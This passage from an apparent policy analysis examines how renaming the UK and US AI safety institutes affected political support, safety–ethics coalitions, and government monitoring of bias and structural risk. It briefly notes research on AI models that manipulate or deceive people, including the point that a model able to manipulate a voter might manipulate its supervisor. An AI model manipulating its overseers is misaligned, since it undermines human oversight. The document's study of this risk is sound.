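An NBC exit poll has the same problem. It found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question joins two subjects, so a voter worried about engineered pathogens would give the same answer as one worried about the water supply. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear and noted that more voters cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks's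 caution carries some weight because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have good reason to claim a victory.

Campaign money is a more direct measure of what organised safety advocates achieved. Much of it passed through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PACs' early results were poor. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that a super PAC linked to Public First, which Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation founded, spent heavily for Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost the primary. Fortune (2026) counted 35 elections by late June in which AI companies on both sides got "very little in return".

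Gage estimates that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups favouring safety or hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million of that and industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million, although the industry side had been far ahead in fundraising in July. Two groups that Gage classes as "AI populists", separate from the safety camp, had the best record, as all eleven candidates they opposed lost.

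Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost in a landslide, so each group's record depended largely on which party it mostly backed. The results therefore don't show that AI safety won seats. They probably do show candidates that they can oppose the industry and still win, which may matter more for legislation.

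None of this evidence concerns the institutes' names or remits. If safety advocates gain from the new Congress, it will be largely because Democrats won for other reasons.

### The campaign against "doomerism"

In late September 2026, a memo circulated in the White House about effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI safety among its causes. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built the movement's network, although Amodei has said he is not a member. The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not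 link them to Amodei.

The survival argument depends on the assumption that bias is the controversial part of AI policy and catastrophic risk is not. The memo, however, attacks concern about catastrophe itself by linking it to cultural causes that conservatives dislike. Dean Ball had noticed much the same association in 2024. It persisted in September 2026, more than a year after the American institute dropped "safety" from its name.

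The campaign may turn out to be narrow, because Trump's allies were mostly after Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had been quarrelling with the administration all year. A senior official told Axios that colleagues had once advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Curi and Caputo did not report any attack on the institute. They described AI safety as a bipartisan concern, and quoted a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company who dismissed what effective altruists say about it. Obernolte's bills show that not all Republicans in Congress had taken the same position as Trump's allies.

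Progressives were also making catastrophic risk a partisan issue. The day before the Axios story, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan sponsored by leading progressives, including Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Safety advocates might welcome the ban. But if Republicans come to know the issue through Sanders, the president's allies can more easily present it as a left-wing cause, and a government office can do little to prevent that by avoiding the word "safety".

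### What voters say about safety and speed

Republican politicians' dislike of the word "safety" does not seem to be widespread among their voters. NOTUS reported that in a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. This national figure limits how far the parties can have differed. If Republicans and people who lean towards them make up 45% of adults, everyone else could supply at most 55 of the 80 percentage points, so at least 56% of Republicans and leaners (25/45) must have agreed. The 45% is an assumption, and the minimum falls to 50% if the true share is 40%. The same calculation applies to Democrats.

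Poll respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and "safety" can cover anything from pathogens to fraud. Carson still counted on public support, telling NOTUS that his side had "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment" against an industry with $100 million and 15%. If he was right, safety advocates didn't need a new label to win over voters, though they may have needed one to persuade a small number of officials and senators.

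A survey experiment could separate the effect of the name from that of the remit. Researchers would show each respondent one of four descriptions of the same testing office, chosen at random, with "safety" or "security" in its name and with bias included in or left out of its remit. Comparing answers across the four versions would show which change mattered to Republicans and whether the same change lost support among Democrats. Even a clear result would apply only to voters, and in 2024 a few senators were enough to block the bills.

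### Whether the renaming won the support

The 2024 House bill had three Republican co-sponsors and eight Democratic ones, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). AIP counts five Republicans and two Democrats on the 2026 bill. The Republican share rose from 27% to 71%, mostly because fewer Democrats signed on.

Members of Congress may mainly support their own president's projects, which would explain that pattern more simply than the survival argument does. In 2024 the institute was Biden's, and the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order behind it. By 2026 the institute was Trump's. That change would be expected to raise Republican interest and lower Democratic interest, and both happened. If Republicans had just been waiting for bias to be removed from the remit, their numbers should also have risen, but Democrats would have had less reason to withdraw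 their support unless they cared about bias. The comparison is only suggestive because there were so few co-sponsors, and the Democrats on the committee did vote for the bill.

AI had also changed by the time the committee met in June 2026, when the export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. Members of either party would have been more willing to fund a testing office then than in September 2024, whatever it was called. Obernolte sponsored the bill both times, so the security label can't be why he supported it.

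In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour government later renamed it. The Conservatives had supported the institute from the start, so the new name cannot be credited with winning them over. Republican objections therefore seem to come more from American politics, or from the American institute's association with Biden, than from a general conservative dislike of AI safety. Support in Parliament stayed broad after the renaming, as the select committee's report of November 2026 showed.

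In January 2027, Democrats will take over the committees that decide the American institute's budget and legal standing, which will be a closer test of whether it can survive. The institute will then need support from Democrats, who founded it, while working under a name and remit that Republicans chose.

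## Experiments and studies on how safety and ethics groups affect each other

Outside Congress, safety advocates often need help from organisations that care more about discrimination or privacy. If the coalition argument is right, these organisations stopped helping once the institutes moved away from bias. They may also have had an older reason to avoid working with safety advocates. Many critics hold that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

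### Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

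Respondents then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines mostly did not lower ratings of immediate harms, contrary to what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

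| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in first study to measure it | Effect in third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values include a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and without a correction three or four would look significant by chance alone.

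Only the second study's fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact fits the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third study did not reproduce it. The range of effects compatible with the third study's data, calculated from the uncorrected p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely. However, the designs differed, because respondents in the second study each rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them.

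Respondents also worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. Whichever headlines they had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence about how members of the public react to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A ministry can't spend the same money on both dangers, even though a person can rate both highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds that leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The British institute's remit is an institutional case, since ministers decided to move bias elsewhere, which required no change in public concern. The experiments also predate both renamings and did not test a message about security.

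### How often the two research communities work together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied collaboration between AI safety and ethics researchers by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were off topic. That left 6,442 papers. From these they built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper.

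In that network, 83.1% of the links were between people in the same field, so about one in six connected a safety researcher with an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five co-authorship steps. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the separation is real but far from total.

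The study probably makes the divide look sharper than it is. Of the 4,564 researchers in the network, 51% had used keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The published percentages (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers) are almost exactly consistent with a calculation that includes only two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed researchers out or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would remove many of the people most likely to cross the divide.

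The claim that contact depends on a handful of brokers is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration comes from co-authorship in general, where a few very prolific people link everyone else.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

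The number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, because the conferences were growing. At most, ethics lost prominence to safety at the big technical conferences, where ethics had 4.2% of the papers in 2025 and safety had 6.4%. Safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, before either government had renamed its institute.

Silva objects that safety research rarely discusses race. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their titles or abstracts and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions normally count social bias in language models as ethics, but Silva also checked what safety papers said about race and found the same gap. The papers' main topics should interest safety advocates more than the growth figures do. Only 28 of the safety papers, 1.3%, were mainly about control, deception, dangerous abilities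 or biological risk. Most dealt with interpretability, attacks on models' safeguards, or training models to behave as intended. Such work may help to prevent a catastrophe, but the field's growth doesn't measure how much research deals with catastrophe directly.

### Confrontation, neglect and cooperation in research papers

Few papers in AI safety or AI ethics discuss the other field at any length. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research. They scored each paper on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the concerns of both. High and low scores on these two scales give four forms of engagement.

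| Form | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Confrontation means trying to discredit the other side, for instance by arguing that fear of future extinction hides harm already done. Coexistence means presenting both sets of concerns without discussing how they conflict. Bridging means stating the disagreements and still building something that serves both fields.

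Hostility between the fields is rare in print, and most of it comes from ethics researchers, who wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their 95.4% figure for it also counts papers that have no reason to mention the other field, such as one about noisy training data.

A language model scored the papers. The researchers then scored 272 of them themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check. Even a good many scoring errors would not change the broad picture, but they might change the exact split among the three rare forms.

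Some of the overlap concerns structural risk. In each of the three rare forms, around 14% to 16% of papers discussed whether competition discourages precautions, and there was large agreement that it does. The main disagreement was over whether developers and governments could make credible promises to cooperate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider this one of the best opportunities for joint work, though few papers have pursued it.

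Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. They mainly studied research with human participants, but also asked about work across disciplines. Technical researchers collaborated outside their own area less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Yet respondents from different disciplines rated the severity of four risks similarly, and on average put biased decisions and human extinction in the same high-risk group.

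The interviewees described practical obstacles more than hostility. One said it was hard to find the right experts in the other field. Another said of a conference meant to bring the communities together that "the safety groups have money and presence". That suggests some resentment over resources, which an institute's decision to drop bias as a topic could aggravate. But Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through that conference, so their sample probably leaves out people who had given up on the other side.

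### The campaign to save state AI laws

In May 2025, three months after the British institute was renamed, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The ban threatened state laws against discrimination as well as any on catastrophic risk. Both the ethics and safety communities therefore stood to lose, which gave their organisations a chance to show whether they would still work together.

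On 19 May more than 100 organisations signed a letter to House leaders, published by the National Consumer Law Center as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The ethics side was well represented, with signatories including the research institute Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose head had defended the American institute in February. The Distributed AI Research Institute also signed. It was an unlikely ally for safety advocates because its founder, Timnit Gebru, has traced the safety movement's intellectual roots to eugenics.

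Fewer safety groups signed, mainly Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which campaigns on both child safety and catastrophic risk. The letter dealt mostly with hiring, housing, health care and children, and mentioned cyber-attacks and biological weapons once, at the end of a list. The signatories wrote that they were "united" on this provision, though they expected to disagree about other parts of the bill.

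Two days later Encode AI helped to lead a second letter from 77 organisations, this one mainly about children, according to Common Sense Media (2025). In June, after the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name, more than 50 civil rights organisations wrote separately to senators in a letter led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The Leadership Conference had also signed the May letter, so its separate letter was not a sign that it had left the alliance.

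Ted Cruz, who had fought the bill to make the American institute permanent, championed the ban in the Senate. He and Marsha Blackburn offered a revised version that exempted child safety laws. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, opponents replied in another coalition letter that states would have to prove that such laws placed no "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems.

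On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Microsoft and Meta had made the ban a top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). MacKenzie reported in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped to organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and to collect over 25,000 petitions from voters.

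The vote is a poor measure of what the alliance achieved. Public Citizen, a consumer group on the same side, also credited 40 state attorneys general, conservative governors and faith leaders. Carson thought the ban failed partly because it threatened laws on children's safety and artists' rights that voters cared about. Any of these could have influenced senators, and it is impossible to tell which did from a near-unanimous vote. But the campaign shows that ethics groups would sign alongside safety groups soon after the British renaming, and that a safety group could help organise them.

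The opponents stayed together when a similar ban came up later. In November 2025, more than 250 organisations asked Congress not to include it in a defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

### From a shared opponent to shared demands

The campaign does not refute the coalition argument, because groups that disagree about what a testing institute should study can still unite against a common opponent. The ban would have wiped out laws that each group valued for its own reasons, so even an ethics group that bitterly resented the British renaming would have signed the letter.

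The analyst Anton Leicht, who had warned that safety concerns could lose out inside larger alliances, wrote in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that it is "very easy" to get child safety groups and unions to oppose a ten-year ban, because the ban blocks "everyone's favorite idea". Winning their support for a particular policy is much harder. A better test is therefore whether such groups will back a demand from safety advocates.

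In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The list is unusually broad politically, but it is little evidence about the divide between safety and ethics, because people signed as individuals and did not commit any organisation to spend time or money on anyone's behalf.

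A 16 September 2026 letter to Senate leaders is more useful, because twenty organisations signed it and it contains specific demands. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which all work on catastrophic risk, as well as Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

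Consumer and good-government groups signed a demand about catastrophe more than a year after both renamings, which counts against the coalition argument. But the organisations best known for research on AI's present harms did not. The Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society, EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology had all signed in May 2025, but none of them signed this letter, and neither did the AI Now Institute.

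Little can be inferred from those absences. Only seven organisations signed both letters, counting Demand Progress and its campaigning arm as one, so well over nine in ten of the original signatories did not sign the second. The organisers may not have asked them, or they may have disliked its talk of existential risk, as some would have in 2023. EPIC, at least, had not changed sides on state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025.

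Seven organisations signed both letters. Five of them work mainly on consumer protection, children, the economy or open government, and the other two are Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Safety advocates therefore seem to be connected to the wider alliance more through groups with broad agendas than through ethics researchers. These groups may care less than ethics researchers do about whether a testing institute studies bias.

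Outside groups from left and right also campaigned together over the government's testing of AI. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Of these campaigns, this one came closest to the institute's own work, but the request was about secrecy and did not require the signatories to agree on which risks the government should test for.

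### Whether the renamings broke any alliance

No organisation in these campaigns publicly stopped working with safety advocates over the institutes' new remits. Neither the May 2025 letter nor the September 2026 letter mentions the institutes. None of the publication studies measured the effect of the renamings, and Bo and colleagues asked about research methods instead. However, this evidence would not reveal a group that quietly stopped working with safety advocates.

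The quarrel between safety and ethics groups predates the renamings. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023, months before Britain founded its institute, the journal Nature ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Before either renaming, while Chuck Schumer was still Senate majority leader, Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* warned that "AI doomers and ethicists" were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. Most of the papers in the publication studies also date from before 2025. If the two communities had little to do with each other as researchers, there was less cooperation for the renamings to disrupt.

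That weakens the coalition argument but doesn't refute it, because the two communities did cooperate in politics, where the argument matters most. A dispute in 2026 shows how safety advocates could lose if that cooperation broke down. More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Like many safety advocates, they wanted to keep the state laws that the draft would override, but this meant opposing the most generous funding the American institute had been offered. Because the draft combined the two, the groups' opposition doesn't show whether they still thought the institute worth defending without bias in its remit.

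Britain is a better place to look for a break between ethics and safety groups, because it explicitly excluded bias from its institute's work. But the campaigns over state laws were American, and the British groups that criticised their government in February 2025 have not faced a comparable threat that would make them choose whether to work with safety advocates.

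## Bias and structural risk in the remits and reports of government bodies

British campaigners who protested in February 2025 feared that nobody in government would keep track of the harms the institute was dropping. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent it was "unclear if there's still a plan to meaningfully address them". The loss on bias was small, because the institute had published very little on it and regulators already had legal powers over it. The gap is more serious for structural risk. British officials have begun to track AI's effect on jobs, but none has the stated task of watching whether competition makes developers cut corners.

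### The institute's early studies of bias

In a February 2024 account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described two studies of bias. The first repeated earlier research on stereotypes in AI-generated pictures, using newer and more varied models. Picture quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced pictures of people with mostly non-white faces.

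In the second study, which was the institute's own, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend giving career advice, then checked whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

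The difference is huge, but it comes from a single example, and the institute gave no average for all the profiles. It prepared its early studies as demonstrations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and wrote that they were not meant as robust evaluations.

The institute was also moving away from bias a year before ministers renamed it. In the same account, it said its next studies of social effects would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs. Hogarth (2024) had just announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead this work.

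The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough measure of what followed. It lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. None of the 97 titles and summaries mentions bias or discrimination, and the two early studies appear only in a general post about evaluations. The blog is not a complete record, since staff may have published papers elsewhere or tested models for bias privately. Still, it supports Kyle's claim that the team's work did not centre on bias. It also weakens the focus argument, since the institute had so little work on bias to drop.

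### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The institute dropped bias but kept social research. One of the 25 earlier posts is labelled "Human Influence", as are four of the 72 later ones, so the share rose from 4% to 6%. Adding posts on work, the everyday use of AI and grants for making society more resilient raises the counts to two and eight, or 8% and 11%. These numbers are so small that one more post in 2024 would have erased either difference. Social research appears to have grown roughly in line with everything else.

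In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* named six areas of risk, two of them social. "Human influence" covers manipulation, deception and emotional bonds with chatbots. "Societal resilience", which the institute called a new activity for 2025, covers risks that appear as AI spreads through the economy, including overreliance on AI and labour market changes that threaten economic stability.

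The agenda also shows that the earlier focus on bias had gone. It included a planned study of whether people who take career advice from AI end up better or worse off, whereas the 2024 study had tested whether the advice depended on the user's class or sex. A model could do well in the new study by helping most users a little, even if it still steered poorer teenagers away from diplomacy.

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had results on three social effects:

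- **Political persuasion.** Larger models changed people's views more in conversation, and training a small model specifically to persuade could make it rival a much larger one. The same methods tended to make models less accurate. But in two randomised trials, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet.
- **Emotional reliance.** In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. During an outage of one companion service, posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate, and many described anxiety or lost sleep.
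- **Financial agents.** The institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let AI move assets or trade, where earlier ones had mostly let it read data. The institute did not check whether the tools worked as advertised.

Safety advocates have reason to value this research, because a model that can manipulate a voter might also manipulate the person supervising it. The institute called such behaviour "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". That may be why this work continued under a security remit when the work on bias did not.

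### Who deals with bias in Britain

Kyle had offered Parliament the Fairness Innovation Challenge as one answer on bias. The previous government opened this grant competition in October 2023 with up to £400,000, about 0.6% of what the security institute now receives in a year. Its winners were chosen in 2024, so Kyle was pointing to projects already under way, not to a replacement for anything the institute would stop doing.

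His other answer was AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for the organisations that buy or sell them. A year later ministers were still giving much the same answer. Hansard's *AI* (2026) records a Conservative peer, Viscount Camrose, complaining that employers often use AI alone to assess job applications. Lord Leong, replying for the government, cited its assurance work and its guidance on responsible AI in recruitment, which employers can ignore.

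Regulators have more power than the institute. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the law against discrimination, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office published its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and it can also fine companies, which the institute never could.

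A regulator is less likely to catch the sort of bias the institute found in 2024. A teenager steered towards history by a chatbot sees only one set of advice and has no reason to complain. The bias becomes visible only when somebody repeats the same test with many invented teenagers, ideally before the model's release, and the institute is the body with early access to models. Britain therefore lost some of its ability to find bias in general-purpose models early, although the institute had barely used that ability.

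### The new meaning of bias in Washington

American officials kept bias as a policy concern but changed what they meant by it. In March 2025 the administration asked the institute's research partners to help reduce "ideological bias". On 23 July it extended this aim to the rest of the government through *America's AI Action Plan* and the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

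The plan instructed the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to manage the risks of their AI systems. The list did not include bias. The 2023 framework had named fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one mark of a trustworthy system. NIST could follow the instruction fully and keep that phrase, but it would find it much harder to keep the framework's explanation of whom such bias harms.

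The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, so a supplier that breaks them can lose the business, whereas nothing the American institute published on bias was enforceable in this way.

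The two ideas of bias can conflict. Suppose a developer finds that its model marks down women's job applications and retrains it to stop. Under the older idea, this removes a bias, but an official applying the order could suspect the developer of adding one. Image generators had already shown both problems. The British researchers worried about models that drew poor people as non-white, while the order criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings.

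The American change has a practical drawback for AI safety advocates. Some hoped that removing bias from the institute's remit would keep the culture war out of AI testing, but the government now tests for bias on its own terms. The order assigned the rule-writing to the White House budget office, in consultation with procurement officials and the White House science office, so the institute at least stayed mostly out of it.

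### How people could lose influence gradually

Structural risk is harder to assign to a regulator because there may be no culprit or faulty product. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, makes the best-known argument about this kind of risk. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people take them up. This gives ordinary people some leverage, even where they have few formal rights.

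If AI does more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. People would still have votes and legal rights, but whoever profits from AI could spend the money on changing the law or public opinion. People who lost influence in one area would then find it harder to keep it in others. Each decision to use AI might be sensible on its own. This could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power, so a model evaluation would not detect it.

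One good objection is that citizens could own shares in AI companies or tax them heavily, and another is that AI could help people understand and challenge their governments. Oil states offer a loose comparison. Many governments that depend on oil money neglect their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, does not. Much depends on whether political rights would last once people had lost their economic leverage, which nobody can test in advance.

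Governments can watch for early signs. One is the share of state revenue that comes from people's work. Suppose wages fall from 60% to 40% of a country's national income while the economy grows by half and tax rates stay the same. The government collects as much from wages as before (40% of 150 is 60), but if it taxes all other income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from workers drops from 60% to 40%. A monitor that recorded only the amount collected from wages would miss this change.

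### What British officials track

British officials have started to collect some of these figures. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) cited a McKinsey analysis in which job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI, against 21% in the least exposed. The government did not conclude that AI was the cause. An occupation can be exposed without any employer in it using AI, and the exposed industries are also hit harder when interest rates rise. A detailed Danish study found no measurable effect of AI on pay or hours.

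The assessment came from a new AI and the Future of Work Unit, which planned to track six groups of indicators, including adoption, job postings, differences between regions and age groups, and "the tax base", which is very close to what the disempowerment argument implies should be monitored. However, the UK government called the specific measures illustrative and said regular updates would depend on agreement across departments.

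The security institute's role was to help by supplying data on what AI can do. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common tasks. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the Lords whether the institute had the expertise and resources to assess such systemic risks. According to Hansard, Leong answered only that it was "well placed to work with" the new unit. Another peer, Lord Pitkeathley, said the government did not seem to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them.

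Four months later the government set up a body that could do so. The AI Economics Institute (2026) belongs jointly to the Treasury and the technology department, and Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. It absorbed the Future of Work Unit and will build economic scenarios and study whether regions, income groups and generations share the gains. More than 20 large companies have agreed to give it data on their use of AI. Like the security institute, it only advises, and it has promised to publish "selected analysis".

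The table compares what someone worried about structural risk would want to measure with what British bodies do.

| What to measure | Who covers it | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, hiring and pay | AI Economics Institute | Inherited the January 2026 review and planned indicators |
| Tax revenue from people's work | AI Economics Institute | Inherited the tax base as a possible indicator |
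| Who receives the gains from AI | AI Economics Institute | Has it in its remit |
| AI's influence on political views | AI Security Institute | Published experiments |
| Emotional reliance on AI | AI Security Institute | Published a survey |
| Decisions left to AI in critical industries | AI Security Institute | Published data on finance |
| Decisions left to AI in public administration | Central government | Keeps a public register of algorithmic tools |
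| Market power of AI developers | Competition and Markets Authority | Published reports in 2023 and 2024 |
| Developers cutting precautions to keep up with rivals | No body has it as a stated task | |

The monitoring argument fails on most rows because somebody has at least started monitoring, though some of the coverage is thin. The public register of algorithmic tools lists the systems departments use, but not how often officials simply accept their recommendations. The competition authority found in 2024 that a handful of big technology companies had more than 90 partnerships and investments among AI developers. But its job is to protect customers and competition, so a company's influence over elections or ministers is largely outside its remit.

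The last row matters most to advocates who fear a race between developers. Officials know about the problem. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists the concentration of advanced AI among companies and nations as a critical uncertainty, and in October 2026 the security institute published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need. Neither publication tracks, year by year, whether companies shorten their testing because a rival is about to release a model. The security institute is probably best placed to notice, since it deals with several of the companies before release. But it depends on their goodwill, which it would risk by publishing the comparison.

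The United States has split the work in a similar way. The 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effect on jobs, and the Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The American institute must assess the state of international competition, but its purpose is to help American companies win, so the officials who do this have little reason to report that the race itself is making AI more dangerous.

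### A possible home for the work

The early British record supports the reply that the old institutes hardly monitored structural risk either. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute studied social effects mainly through people's interactions with AI and the tasks they used it for. It said it was surveying other risks and would eventually build the capacity to work on them. The team that studies how AI spreads through society was formed later, after the institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for that team, including overreliance on AI in energy and telecommunications networks and instability in financial markets, where many AI agents might react to one another.

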